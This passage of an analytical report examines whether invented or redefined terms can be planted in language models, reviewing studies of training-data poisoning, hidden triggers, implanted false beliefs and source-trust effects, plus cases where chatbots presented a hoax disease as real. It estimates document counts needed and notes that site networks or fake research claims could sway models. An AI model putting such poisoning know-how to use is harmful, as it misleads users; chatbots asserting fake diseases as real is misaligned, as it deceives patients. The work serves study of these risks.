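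Gibberish may also be unusually easy to teach. The random tokens came from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so even a model that had learned to expect gibberish would have a loss of at least ln 200,000, or about 12.2, per token. Most tokens in an ordinary English definition have a far lower loss. The poisoned documents were therefore probably much harder to predict than a glossary entry would be, and training adjusts the weights more when the model's predictions are badly wrong.

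The researchers didn't test whether the trigger would survive realistic post-training, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. The lowest dose in the propaganda experiment described earlier was a similar amount of text, about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, and instruction tuning removed most of the effect.

Adding clean text can help implant a behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that 5,000 planted examples had no visible effect alone but created a hidden trigger once they added 100,000 similar examples without the trigger, apparently because the model could learn from the contrast what to associate with the behaviour. This still required a minimum number of planted examples, so a large corpus wouldn't make up for having only one page.

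### Adding and removing documents during pretraining

All the belief experiments above started with a finished model. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) instead changed the pretraining data. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published the training data in order and copies of the model saved at many points during training. The team could return to a saved copy, change the data that came next, repeat that part of training and compare the results.

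The researchers began with facts that the model first got right at the end of a given stretch of training, such as the capital of France. They then replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both "Paris" and "France" with an unrelated one, and did the same for the other facts. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. The model stopped learning these facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was up to 44 percent of the documents in a stretch.

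They also moved relevant documents forward from the next stretch of data. The model then learned more of the facts early, but never all of them.

School science questions gave a similar result. For each question that the smaller model had just learned to answer, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that a keyword search ranked as most relevant. Accuracy on those questions fell from 90 to 48 percent, still well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Many of the documents were only loosely related to the question. In samples from several sets of questions, GPT-5 judged that about 10 to 61 percent of the documents had enough information for a correct answer, depending on the questions and the search method.

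The model thus seems to learn an ordinary fact from many documents, including some that never state it. The experiments covered short stretches early in training, and earlier data could explain some of what the model still knew after a removal. Even so, a coined word has much less support than any of these facts. If only one glossary page uses "drellance", a model trained without that page would not learn the word, and a model trained on it might still learn nothing from it.

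The same method could test the premise about glossaries cheaply. Researchers could add 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 pages about drellance to one stretch of OLMo's training data, rerun training on that stretch, and prompt the model with "Drellance is". Further training on unchanged data would show how quickly the model forgot what it had learned.

### New words and old words

Research on false claims suggests that a coinage should be easier to implant than a redefinition. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each false claim before training. On most of their measures, this probability explained about 60 percent of the variation in how firmly the claims took hold.

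A newly coined term is most like an event after the knowledge cutoff, because the model has learned nothing that contradicts it. In one test, the team planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to separate true from false statements, including the planted ones. The probe detected none of the false claims about events after the cutoff, though it caught most of the others. The model found many of the after-cutoff claims plausible even before it was trained on them, so that training doesn't fully explain its belief in them. A model may also fail to learn a term that nothing contradicts. In the study of new Korean words, five models could define at most 30 percent of the words from the year of their cutoff, even though people were already using those words.

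If a page redefines "honesty" in a way that conflicts sharply with all the word's ordinary uses, the new definition may resemble an egregious falsehood and take more than 10,000 documents to implant. A small change, such as a slightly narrower definition of "agent", should take less text because it conflicts less with ordinary use, but it would also have less effect on what the model says.

The comparison with false facts is imperfect because words can have several meanings. Cakes have one usual baking temperature, but a model can learn that "mouse" means an animal in some contexts and a computer device in others. It could also learn a glossary's sense of "honesty" without losing the ordinary one.

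The contrast effect that Clarke and colleagues found suggests that a model could come to associate a new definition with a website's name if every page with that definition names the site and the rest of the corpus uses the word normally. The model would then use the new sense when someone mentioned the site and the ordinary sense everywhere else. Nobody has tested this with definitions, but it would be fairly harmless, because the worry about redefinitions concerns conversations in which nobody has mentioned the site.

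### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments show that text alone can give a model a false belief that it applies and defends. They are a less reliable guide to how many web pages would have the same effect during pretraining. In the main experiments by Slocum and colleagues, half the documents supported one claim, whereas a glossary page is one of billions of pages in pretraining. The models were also trained on these documents after post-training, so no later training could weaken the effect.

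Such concentrated training also leaves traces in a model's activations that can reveal what the training was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the originals by feeding both versions unrelated web text and examining how their activations differed on the first five tokens. An AI agent that could see these differences and ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for an agent that could ask fifty questions but couldn't see the differences.

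The researchers think the models overfitted, learning a bias toward one subject in all text because every training document was about it. When they removed this bias from two of the three models they examined closely, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced the bias, but in one small model it also clearly weakened the planted belief. Some of the apparent belief after narrow training may therefore depend on the training documents all being about one subject, whereas a glossary in a pretraining corpus would be scattered among unrelated text.

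These differences suggest that pretraining would need at least as many documents as fine-tuning to produce an equally deep belief, but the thousands used by Slocum and colleagues aren't a strict minimum. Most of their claims contradicted what the model already knew, which a newly coined term doesn't, and their tests required much more than recitation. The results of Souly and colleagues also suggest that a large amount of other text in the corpus may only slightly raise the number of documents needed. Comparisons within the fine-tuning experiments probably apply to pretraining better than the document totals do. For example, it would be surprising if implausible claims needed less text than plausible ones during pretraining.

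### A glossary of 200 terms

Suppose the drellance glossary grows to 200 terms and gives each its own page. The table sets it against the experiments.

| Case | Documents per claim, trigger or term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | 2,000 to 10,000 | The model usually begins to believe the claim |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 | The trigger works |
| Souly and colleagues | 100 | The trigger fails |
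| Berglund and colleagues | 30 wordings | The model describes half of the invented names correctly |
| The glossary | 1 | Untested |

If about 4 in 100 crawled pages survive filtering, as estimated earlier for one strict pipeline, only about 8 of the 200 terms would reach the corpus, with one page each. Even if every page survived, the glossary would hold 200,000 tokens at an average of 1,000 per page, a fifth of the smallest amount that usually produced belief in a single claim.

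At the same survival rate, getting 2,000 documents about one term into the corpus would take 50,000 crawled pages, and covering all 200 terms would take 10 million. The pages would also have to differ enough to get past the filters that remove near-copies. A developer who rewrote web pages as training data might turn one surviving page into several, but hardly thousands.

Based on these figures, one page per term is very unlikely to make a model use a definition as true across different tasks. A single page might still teach a model to recite part of a definition, especially for an unusual word with no other meaning, but none of these experiments tested that.

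Anything that appears on all 200 pages is repeated much more often than any one term. If every page names the author and the framework, and forty entries mention drellance, a model would have 200 chances to learn the names and about forty to learn something about the word. A large glossary might therefore teach a model that its author is an authority on chatbots more effectively than it teaches any of the definitions.

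An author with enough pages could also concentrate them on a few terms. The programme of subject vocabularies described earlier would define over 67,000 terms, and with one page each, a term would have almost no chance of being learned. The same number of varied documents about ten terms would provide 6,700 for each, within the range where planted beliefs usually emerged, provided they all survived filtering. Drellance could more easily reach such numbers if other people found the word useful and wrote about it, but by then it would no longer be an unvetted term.

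## Whether claiming authority makes a definition stick

A glossary with one page per term could still have some influence if its claim to authority led models to learn more from each page. The drellance entry, for example, ends with "Canonical definition, version 1.0". Such a label could have this effect if models learn during ordinary training which kinds of text to learn more from later. Researchers call this implicit meta-learning and have produced it on a small scale.

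### One reliable tag and one unreliable tag

The idea goes back to a 2023 experiment that Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) published in full in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on six questions and answers about each of 4,000 famous people, such as what they did and where they lived. They replaced the names with random aliases, so one training example might ask what xyz did and give the answer "Queen".

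Separate examples defined the aliases, each with a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was a random six-character string in place of the word "define", so the model couldn't have learned anything about it beforehand.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and questions together. Two tags each marked the definitions of 1,000 people. Definitions with the first tag were always reliable, so if one identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Those with the second tag never were. One might identify abc as Socrates while the answers said that abc had lived in the UK. Treating a definition as true helped the model predict the answers only if the definition had the first tag.

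The second stage contained only definitions, with new aliases for 320 new people per tag. It had no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently, and the training loss was almost the same for both. When the team then asked about the new aliases, the model more often answered as if a definition were true if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call the differences "small but significant". They repeated the experiment 20 times with fresh aliases and tags.

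The result counts as meta-learning because the first stage of training changed how much the model learned from the same kind of text in the second. If the model had only learned in the first stage which definitions were true, that would be ordinary learning. The meta-learning is implicit because nobody designed the training to produce it. Some algorithms are designed to find weights from which later training will work well, but here ordinary next-token prediction produced such weights.

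### How a tag could change what a model learns

One possible explanation involves gradients. The gradient of a text's loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how the loss would change if that weight changed. Training on a definition moves the weights against the definition's gradient, which also affects the loss on a related question:

change in the question's loss ≈ −(step size) × (definition's gradient · question's gradient)

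If the gradients for a definition and its matching question point in similar directions, their product is positive, and training on the definition makes the correct answer more likely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, gradients for those with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with gradients for the matching questions. The squared distance between the gradients, another measure of similarity, showed no such effect, and the researchers don't consider the mechanism settled.

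The model may simply have learned that one tag means "is" and the other "is not", but Krasheninnikov objects that this wouldn't explain why it learned differently from new definitions, only how it interpreted tags that were in its input. He makes this point in his summary of the paper, posted under the same title in July 2024. The team also trained a model on definitions with the words "is" and "is not". The "is" definitions had more effect when the team asked directly who an alias stood for, but not when they asked about attributes such as the person's country. An entry that explains what drellance is not might therefore still teach a model some of the wrong associations.

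The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and grew with size, partly because the task requires knowledge that smaller models lack, such as that Socrates didn't live in the UK. It also appeared in other language models and, in simplified versions of the task, in a small model trained from scratch and an image classifier.

The effect tended to be stronger when training batches were smaller, meaning the model updated its weights after fewer examples. It practically disappeared when each batch contained nearly the whole dataset, but the model also lost much of its accuracy. A pretraining batch is large in absolute terms but a tiny fraction of the corpus, so it is hard to tell from this how strong the effect would be in pretraining.

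### Where the label has to stand

Word order also mattered. When the question asked directly for a person's name, the effect appeared only if the definition ended with that name, partly because of the reversal curse. A glossary that gives the term before its meaning uses the order in which the effect appeared.

The drellance entry, however, puts its claim to authority after the definition, where it is less effective. The model predicts each token from only the tokens before it, so a label after the definition can't change what the model learns from predicting the definition, only what it learns from predicting the label. In the experiment, putting the tag at the end removed the effect on direct questions and left a weaker one on the other questions.

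The label "Canonical definition" would be more likely to make a definition stick if it appeared at the start of each entry. A banner at the top of the page is also well placed, but an extraction program may delete it.

### A tag the model had never met

The second stage also included definitions with a third random tag that had not appeared in the first. When asked directly who the aliases stood for, the model did better on those with this unknown tag than on those with the reliable one. One might expect the reverse, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they are unsure how to explain the result. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on aliases with the reliable tag.

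The clearest result is that a bad record reduced learning, while a good record didn't consistently give a source an advantage over an unknown one. This is mildly encouraging for anyone writing a new glossary, since its labels may have no record.

A model can also rely on a source's mistakes when the source is usually right. In another version, one tag was right about 95 percent of the time and the other was wrong about 95 percent of the time, instead of always. The model relied more on false definitions with the mostly reliable tag than on true definitions with the mostly unreliable one, even though its training questions contradicted the false definitions.

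### Evidence from news sources and writing styles

Named sources can work like the random tags. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each one. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included a description without a source that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then tested whether the model would follow the more reliable outlet on the other 20. Its answers matched TechNews 92 percent of the time when TechNews had been right about three-quarters of the chatbots, and 60 percent of the time when the two outlets had been equally reliable. The model only had to recall a description, though, and early attempts to test whether it would also act on one were inconclusive.

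Models also seem to acquire such preferences in pretraining. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both versions, then checked which version's facts the model assigned a higher probability.

| Styles compared | Share of test statements favouring the first |
|---|---|
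| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

These preferences are modest, since 50 percent would mean no preference. In a separate test on Pythia models, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour the styles whose content has agreed with other text. To test this, they added biographies so that the novels agreed with most of the data. The preference for newspapers reversed, and it disappeared when the two styles had equal support. In the same way, they created a preference for one group of invented newspapers over another. The model also learned to favour issues of a single paper according to whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

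Claimed authority had much less effect in a direct test with planted false claims. Slocum and colleagues revised their synthetic documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all. These changes made no real difference to how firmly the model treated the false claims as true. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly mattered more.

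These results are compatible. Slocum and colleagues used thousands of documents that all supported the same claim, so a respected name had little left to add. The other experiments mostly gave the model conflicting accounts, where a source's record or style could favour one over the other. Such cues may matter even without a conflict, because Li and colleagues also found that models learned formal text faster when nothing contradicted it. Still, authority should help least where many documents already agree.

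### What training rewards

In these experiments, models learned more from a text if similar text had helped them predict other text. The word "canonical" has no special status in this process. If pages containing it have usually agreed with the rest of the corpus, it could work like the reliable tag. If it has mostly appeared on pages that other text contradicted, it could have the opposite effect. The word also appears in mathematics, religious history and the code of web pages, so a model may have learned very little about whether it indicates a good definition.

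*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes implicit meta-learning as a kind of inference in which the model works out from its training data how reliable a source is. On either account, a model can treat a new text as useful because of how it looks. As Krasheninnikov points out, the text only needs to share features with text that was useful before.

This leads to two opposite predictions about private glossaries. The first is that models will discount them. The meaning of "drellance" doesn't help a model predict any page outside the glossary, because no other page uses the word. A model trained on many such glossaries might learn that version numbers, "normative" labels and strange nouns mark definitions that are never needed again, and so learn less from the next one.

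The second prediction is that models will learn more from private glossaries because the glossaries resemble encyclopedias. "Drellance is a chatbot's growing tendency to..." has the same form as many opening sentences about real things, and those sentences helped models predict other text. A model that has learned to make more use of text in this style could do the same when the word is invented.

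The evidence above for discounting unreliable sources comes from experiments in which other training text contradicted those sources. Nothing contradicts the definition of drellance, so the same discounting may not occur. The unknown tag, which had no record of agreement or disagreement, carried no penalty on direct questions.

However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which "useful" documents were those on subjects that the data covered often. Putting a fixed string in front of these documents helped the model learn them. This suggests that a model can also learn to give less weight to subjects that rarely come up.

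The resemblance to encyclopedias probably matters more, at least for now. Encyclopedic prose is common enough for a model to learn a lot about it, while private glossaries are probably too rare for a model to learn as a separate category. But the advantage is likely to be small. The model followed even a newspaper over a novel only about 64 percent of the time. A preference of that size could help decide between two definitions a model has already learned, but it could hardly replace the hundreds or thousands of documents that other experiments needed.

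The argument about unvetted pages only requires that claiming authority not reduce uptake of a definition, and nothing here suggests that it usually would. There is very little support for the stronger claim that writing "canonical" on a page increases uptake.

### An isolated glossary and a network of sites

The two predictions differ if other sites start using the glossary's terms. For example, two authors might each publish 400 pages. The first runs an isolated glossary with 400 terms and one page for each. The second defines only 20 terms, including "drellance", on one site and runs 19 others that use them. One of these sites has reviews of chatbots for drellance, another has an interview about it, and a third has a complaint that a software update made it worse. Each of these 20 terms has one definition and 19 pages that use it in the defined sense.

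Learning a definition from the isolated glossary only helps a model predict the page that contains it. In the network, the definition also helps the model predict the reviews, interviews and complaints, a property it shares with the reliable tag in the experiment. One person wrote all 20 pages, but this does not affect the loss.

An experimenter could build both cases and add a third, in which the 19 other pages use the word in a different sense. A model would train on all three, with each site using its own layout and label. The experimenter would then add one new definition to each site but, as in the second stage described above, no pages that use it.

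| Site's earlier definitions | Likely uptake of its next definition |
|---|---|
| Nobody else uses the terms | Low or average, depending on which prediction is right |
| 19 other pages agree with each one | Highest |
| 19 other pages contradict each one | Lowest |

The experimenter would isolate the effect of the claim by repeating the experiment without the word "canonical". If implicit meta-learning works as described, removing the word should change little as long as the site is still recognisable by other features, such as its name or layout.

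The network's second advantage is that it provides more text about each term. The new definitions in the last step separate the two effects. Each appears on only one page, so any difference in uptake would have to come from the site's record.

Agreement among the pages could protect false definitions as well as useful ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how much probability the model gave the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have produced:

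share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59 percent, so it mildly favored the correct solution. When the errors all followed one false rule, it scored 48.8 percent, apparently falling below 50 percent because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Models with up to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast.

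Krestnikov did find an exception: another kind of false rule lost ground to the correct solutions at every size tested. He also withdrew an earlier claim that models reject false rules more strongly when the rules are more complicated. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, and mathematics is unlike vocabulary. But the main result suggests that training may offer little protection against mistakes that are consistent with each other. An author whose 20 sites contradict each other would be at a disadvantage compared with one whose sites agree.

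Frequency still limits what a network can do. Krestnikov's models favoured the consistent false rule in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the training texts followed it, and in 90 percent when 80 percent of the texts did. Twenty sites would therefore be far more effective at defining a coinage such as "drellance" than at redefining "honesty".

A network's pages also have to pass the filters described earlier. If 4 in 100 pages survive, then on average less than one of 20 pages about drellance would reach the corpus, so the author would need a far larger network or more lenient filters.

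One author's network doesn't count as adoption in the sense defined earlier, but that distinction makes no difference in training. On this account, the cross-links that the Mycal glossary recommends would matter much less than other pages where the definition helps predict the text. Real adoption would also produce such pages, with much less effort by the author.

### What makes a retrieved page persuasive

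A claim of authority might also influence a model that finds the glossary through search. This differs from influence during training because the model can compare the page with others, and its post-training may have included instructions for handling sources.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product and asked which value was correct. All the models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Most favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users.

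The researchers had invented every source, so an official-sounding name was enough without a real agency's record behind it. A glossary published by the "Civil Registry of Machine Vocabulary" might influence search-based answers more than the same glossary on a personal blog. This result gives more reason to worry about claims of authority than anything from the training experiments.

However, repetition could outweigh the source's name. When the same table appeared twice, under two social media accounts, the models switched to it from the government's version. They also switched when both copies came from a single account, even though the second copy added no evidence. When one table listed both accounts as its sources, they mostly stayed with the government's version. The repeated text seems to have mattered more than the number of accounts behind it. A network of sites could exploit this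 if a search returned several of its pages.

The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a current chatbot may do better. Schuster and colleagues also used extra training and a prompt about credibility to reduce one small model's bias towards repeated text by up to 79 percent, while preserving most of its original preferences among sources.

The appearance of careful research is persuasive as well. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of some quantity, such as how many customers a company retains. They measured the pull of one source as follows:

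pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (that source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A pull of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and a pull of 1 means it adopted the dissenting source's figure. A bare claim had very little pull. A plausible description of the method moved the models most of the way towards the dissenting figure, and adding statistics increased the pull further. Impossible statistics increased it about 74 percent as much as valid ones did. Jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect.

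In one example, the other sources put customer retention at about 82 percent, while an analyst claimed 49 percent with an implausibly narrow margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning included a remark that the margin looked suspicious, but its estimate was still 52 to 55 percent, a pull of 0.8 to 0.9 toward the analyst's figure. All six models nearly always identified the problem when asked to review the statistics in the same kind of claim by itself.

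"Canonical definition, version 1.0" looks more like a bare claim than a description of a method, though *Trust, but Don't Verify* didn't test definitions. An entry that said "we measured drellance in 2,400 conversations" would probably be more persuasive, even if nobody had measured anything. Warnings in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Some made certain models trust impossible statistics less, but those models then trusted valid statistics less too.

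*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes another benchmark's distinction between misjudging a source's reliability and failing to use a correct judgement. The models that spotted the impossible margin and followed the analyst anyway made the second mistake. Asking a chatbot whether a glossary looks trustworthy therefore doesn't show how much the glossary will influence its answers. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the models stated the opposite preference to the one their answers showed.

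## Invented terms that chatbots have repeated

Outside the laboratory, people have occasionally caught chatbots presenting invented terms as real. Such a term may have come from the model's weights, from a page the system had just fetched, or from the question itself, because models readily make up explanations of unfamiliar words.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the New York hospital group wrote fictional patient scenarios, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading models. Nobody had published anything about these terms, so the models could not have learned them or looked them up. The models still accepted the made-up term in 50 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and the settings. A cautionary instruction in the prompt lowered the average from 66 to 44 percent.

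A chatbot may talk fluently about an invented disease without having any information about it. Its answer is evidence that it learned about the disease in training or retrieved a page about it only if the answer contains a detail that the chatbot couldn't have taken from the question or inferred from the disease's name.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" in 2024 to show her students how information gets into a chatbot. According to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*, she chose the name because it sounded ridiculous, and because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no doctor would use for an eye condition. Chris Stokel-Walker told the story in a *Nature* feature in April 2026, and Osmanovic Thunström gave her own account in a Scientific American podcast interview, *This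 researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Two posts about bixonimania appear on Medium, a blogging site |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe it as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | A preprint server posts a fake study, submitted on 15 April |
| 6 May 2024 | The server posts a second fake study |
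| 27 November 2024 | *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, publishes a paper that cites the hoax |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes its feature |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second fake study |

The team filled both studies with jokes so that any attentive reader would realise they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) also lists Tippet, Thurberg and Deep as authors. It reports a program that detects the condition with 92 percent accuracy, but states that "this entire paper is made up". It also thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The second study, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation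 "for its work in advanced trickery".

Other clues require some knowledge to notice. Both studies give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The second sorts participants into Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, although the real scale has six types, numbered I to VI.

The plain admissions that the disorder is fictional are all in the body of the studies. The first abstract describes a rare disorder that affects about 1 in 90,000 people, and a system that fetched only the abstract would have found no statement that the disorder was fictional. Some glossary authors state limits on their own authority, and a system that fetched only part of a glossary could miss those statements too.

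The studies also cite earlier work on bixonimania, including papers dated 2022 and 2023, before anyone had coined the word. A reader who didn't check the references would have thought the condition had a small literature. Most private glossaries don't include citations like these.

### Whether the chatbots had learned it

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports chatbot answers, published by *Nature*, about the invented disease bixonimania. Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. According to NDTV, Perplexity, a search service built on language models, gave a prevalence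 of one in 90,000.

The dates practically rule out training as the source of the first two answers. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn't Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, and NDTV gives the same date for Gemini's. That was 29 days after the blog posts and two days before the team submitted its first preprint. No developer crawls the web, pretrains a model, post-trains it and releases it in a month. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Search could have found the blog posts within days.

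Copilot's answer could have been a guess, since "intriguing and relatively rare" would suit almost any unfamiliar disease. Gemini's answer mentioned blue light, which is much harder to guess from the name, so Gemini had probably retrieved one of the posts, unless the question mentioned blue light. Perplexity's figure is the best evidence of retrieval because it matches the number in the first preprint's abstract, and a model is unlikely to have produced that number by chance.

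Osmanovic Thunström puts more emphasis on training, and mentions only in passing that the systems also take real-time information from the internet. In the interview with Scientific American, she explains that Common Crawl supplies most of the data for commercial models, and that she gave her invented researcher a university because models treat universities as good sources. She had expected a filter to stop the preprints and thought the blogs contained too few mentions to matter, so she was surprised when the chatbots picked up both immediately. Live search would explain the speed. It would also explain why no filter stopped the preprints, because the filters that remove most web pages from a pretraining corpus don't apply to pages fetched live.

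She also described the symptoms without naming the condition. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out pain, mentioned long hours at a screen and said she was considering blue-light glasses. By then her answers contained most of the hoax's definition, and a system that searched for "pink eyelids" and "blue light" could have found the word on a page without having learned it. The exchange therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model could get from a description to a word on its own, which the reversal curse makes difficult.

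### A citation, a retraction and a correction

The word "bixonimania" entered the medical literature in November 2024. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes and found that those with more severe cases spent more time on screens. Discussing this result, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and said research on the mechanism was under way.

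Nobody has shown how the reference got into the paper. Its authors may have taken it from a chatbot, or found the preprint themselves and read only the abstract. The journal retracted the paper after *Nature* contacted it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease".

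This was adoption by the definition used earlier, and the paper had passed peer review, so one citation is weak evidence that anyone has checked a term. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible for chatbots that use search, but she doesn't describe a comparison that would isolate the paper's effect.

By 2026, training had become a more plausible explanation because the posts, preprints and journal article had been online long enough to enter new models' pretraining data. That March, ChatGPT described bixonimania as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then called it real when *Nature* asked again a few days later. Different search results or the randomness in chatbots' word choice could explain the change. Repeating the question with search switched off would have been more informative.

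Since the hoax became widely known, several chatbots have started answering correctly. A Google spokesperson told *Nature* that the original answer reflected an earlier model, and OpenAI said its technology had improved at providing accurate medical information. Both may be right, but the answers could have improved without a better model, because a search for "bixonimania" now finds news stories about the hoax and a Wikipedia article that calls the disease fake. The preprint server has also replaced the text of Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* with a notice that its content was fabricated.

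The publicity makes it harder to tell whether any model had learned the disease as real. A model trained on text from after April 2026 will mostly have seen bixonimania described as a famous fake. The best remaining test would use a model with a knowledge cutoff between late 2024 and March 2026. With search off, a tester could ask what causes bixonimania and what causes "daxorimania", a control word that nobody has written about. If the model mentioned blue light only for bixonimania, that would suggest it had learned something from the hoax.

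### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which nobody meant to invent, is stronger evidence that chatbots pick up such terms in training. Scientists use scanning electron microscopes, but vegetative electron microscopy does not exist. Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced the phrase in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (The Conversation, 2025).

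The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has been traced to two separate mistakes. In the 1950s, a bacteriology journal printed two papers in columns, and when they were later digitised, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase then appeared in the English text of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

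Researchers tested which models had learned the term "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the original papers and checking how they continued the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what was publicly known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

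GPT-3 had no web search and was unlikely to produce this particular nonsense by chance, so the phrase was almost certainly in its weights. The evidence that the phrase came from Common Crawl is weaker, because GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 and might have memorised a rare phrase that GPT-2 did not, even if both had trained on it.

The case makes it more plausible that a model can learn a phrase from very few original sources. It is hard to say how few, because databases and indexing sites copy abstracts, sometimes inexactly. The test also checked only whether a model had learned the sequence of words. A model that continues a passage with "vegetative electron microscopy" may not have learned what the term is supposed to mean, and no page ever defined it. An author whose glossary achieved the same result would have got a term into the model without its meaning.

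The researchers call the phrase a "digital fossil" and consider it nearly impossible to remove. Common Crawl is too large for most outsiders to search and clean, and companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone else to find the error. A developer could delete every page that contains the phrase, but this would also delete the articles that explain why it is wrong. Cleaning the corpus would not fix models already trained on it. If scientists use those models to write or translate papers, the phrase can get into new publications, which later crawls then collect.

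### Data voids

Hardly any text existed to contradict either term when chatbots first reproduced it. A data void is a subject on which people have published so little that a few pages supply nearly everything a reader or model can find. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine, introduced the term in 2018. *Data Voids* (2019), which he wrote with the researcher danah boyd, describes how manipulators exploit these gaps. One method is to coin a phrase, publish pages about it, and then get journalists or politicians to repeat it. People who search for the phrase find the manipulators' pages first. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of "crisis actor", which conspiracy theorists used to claim that victims of mass shootings were performers.

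An invented word creates its own data void. Before March 2024, nobody could have written that bixonimania was fake, because nobody had heard of it. A search for the word could return only pages by its inventor or pages that had copied from them. Doctors had written a great deal about eyelid discolouration without using the word, but omitting a disease doesn't look like denying that it exists.

A model in training is in a similar situation, which may be why models in the experiments described earlier easily learned planted claims about events after their knowledge cutoff.

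A page that redefines a common word usually has to compete with many other sources. Someone who asks what "honesty" means will get dictionaries and philosophy articles, with a private glossary far down the list if it appears at all. A narrower question can still have very few sources. Millions of pages discuss honesty, but perhaps only one discusses "honesty as a normative constraint on machine-first publishing", and a chatbot asked about that phrase would have little else to draw on.

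Data voids are also fairly easy to fill. New pages filled the void around bixonimania within days of the *Nature* feature, and they did not have to compete with millions of older ones. But someone has to notice the term and care enough to write about it, which is more likely for a fake disease than for an obscure word about chatbots.

### The dispute over propaganda

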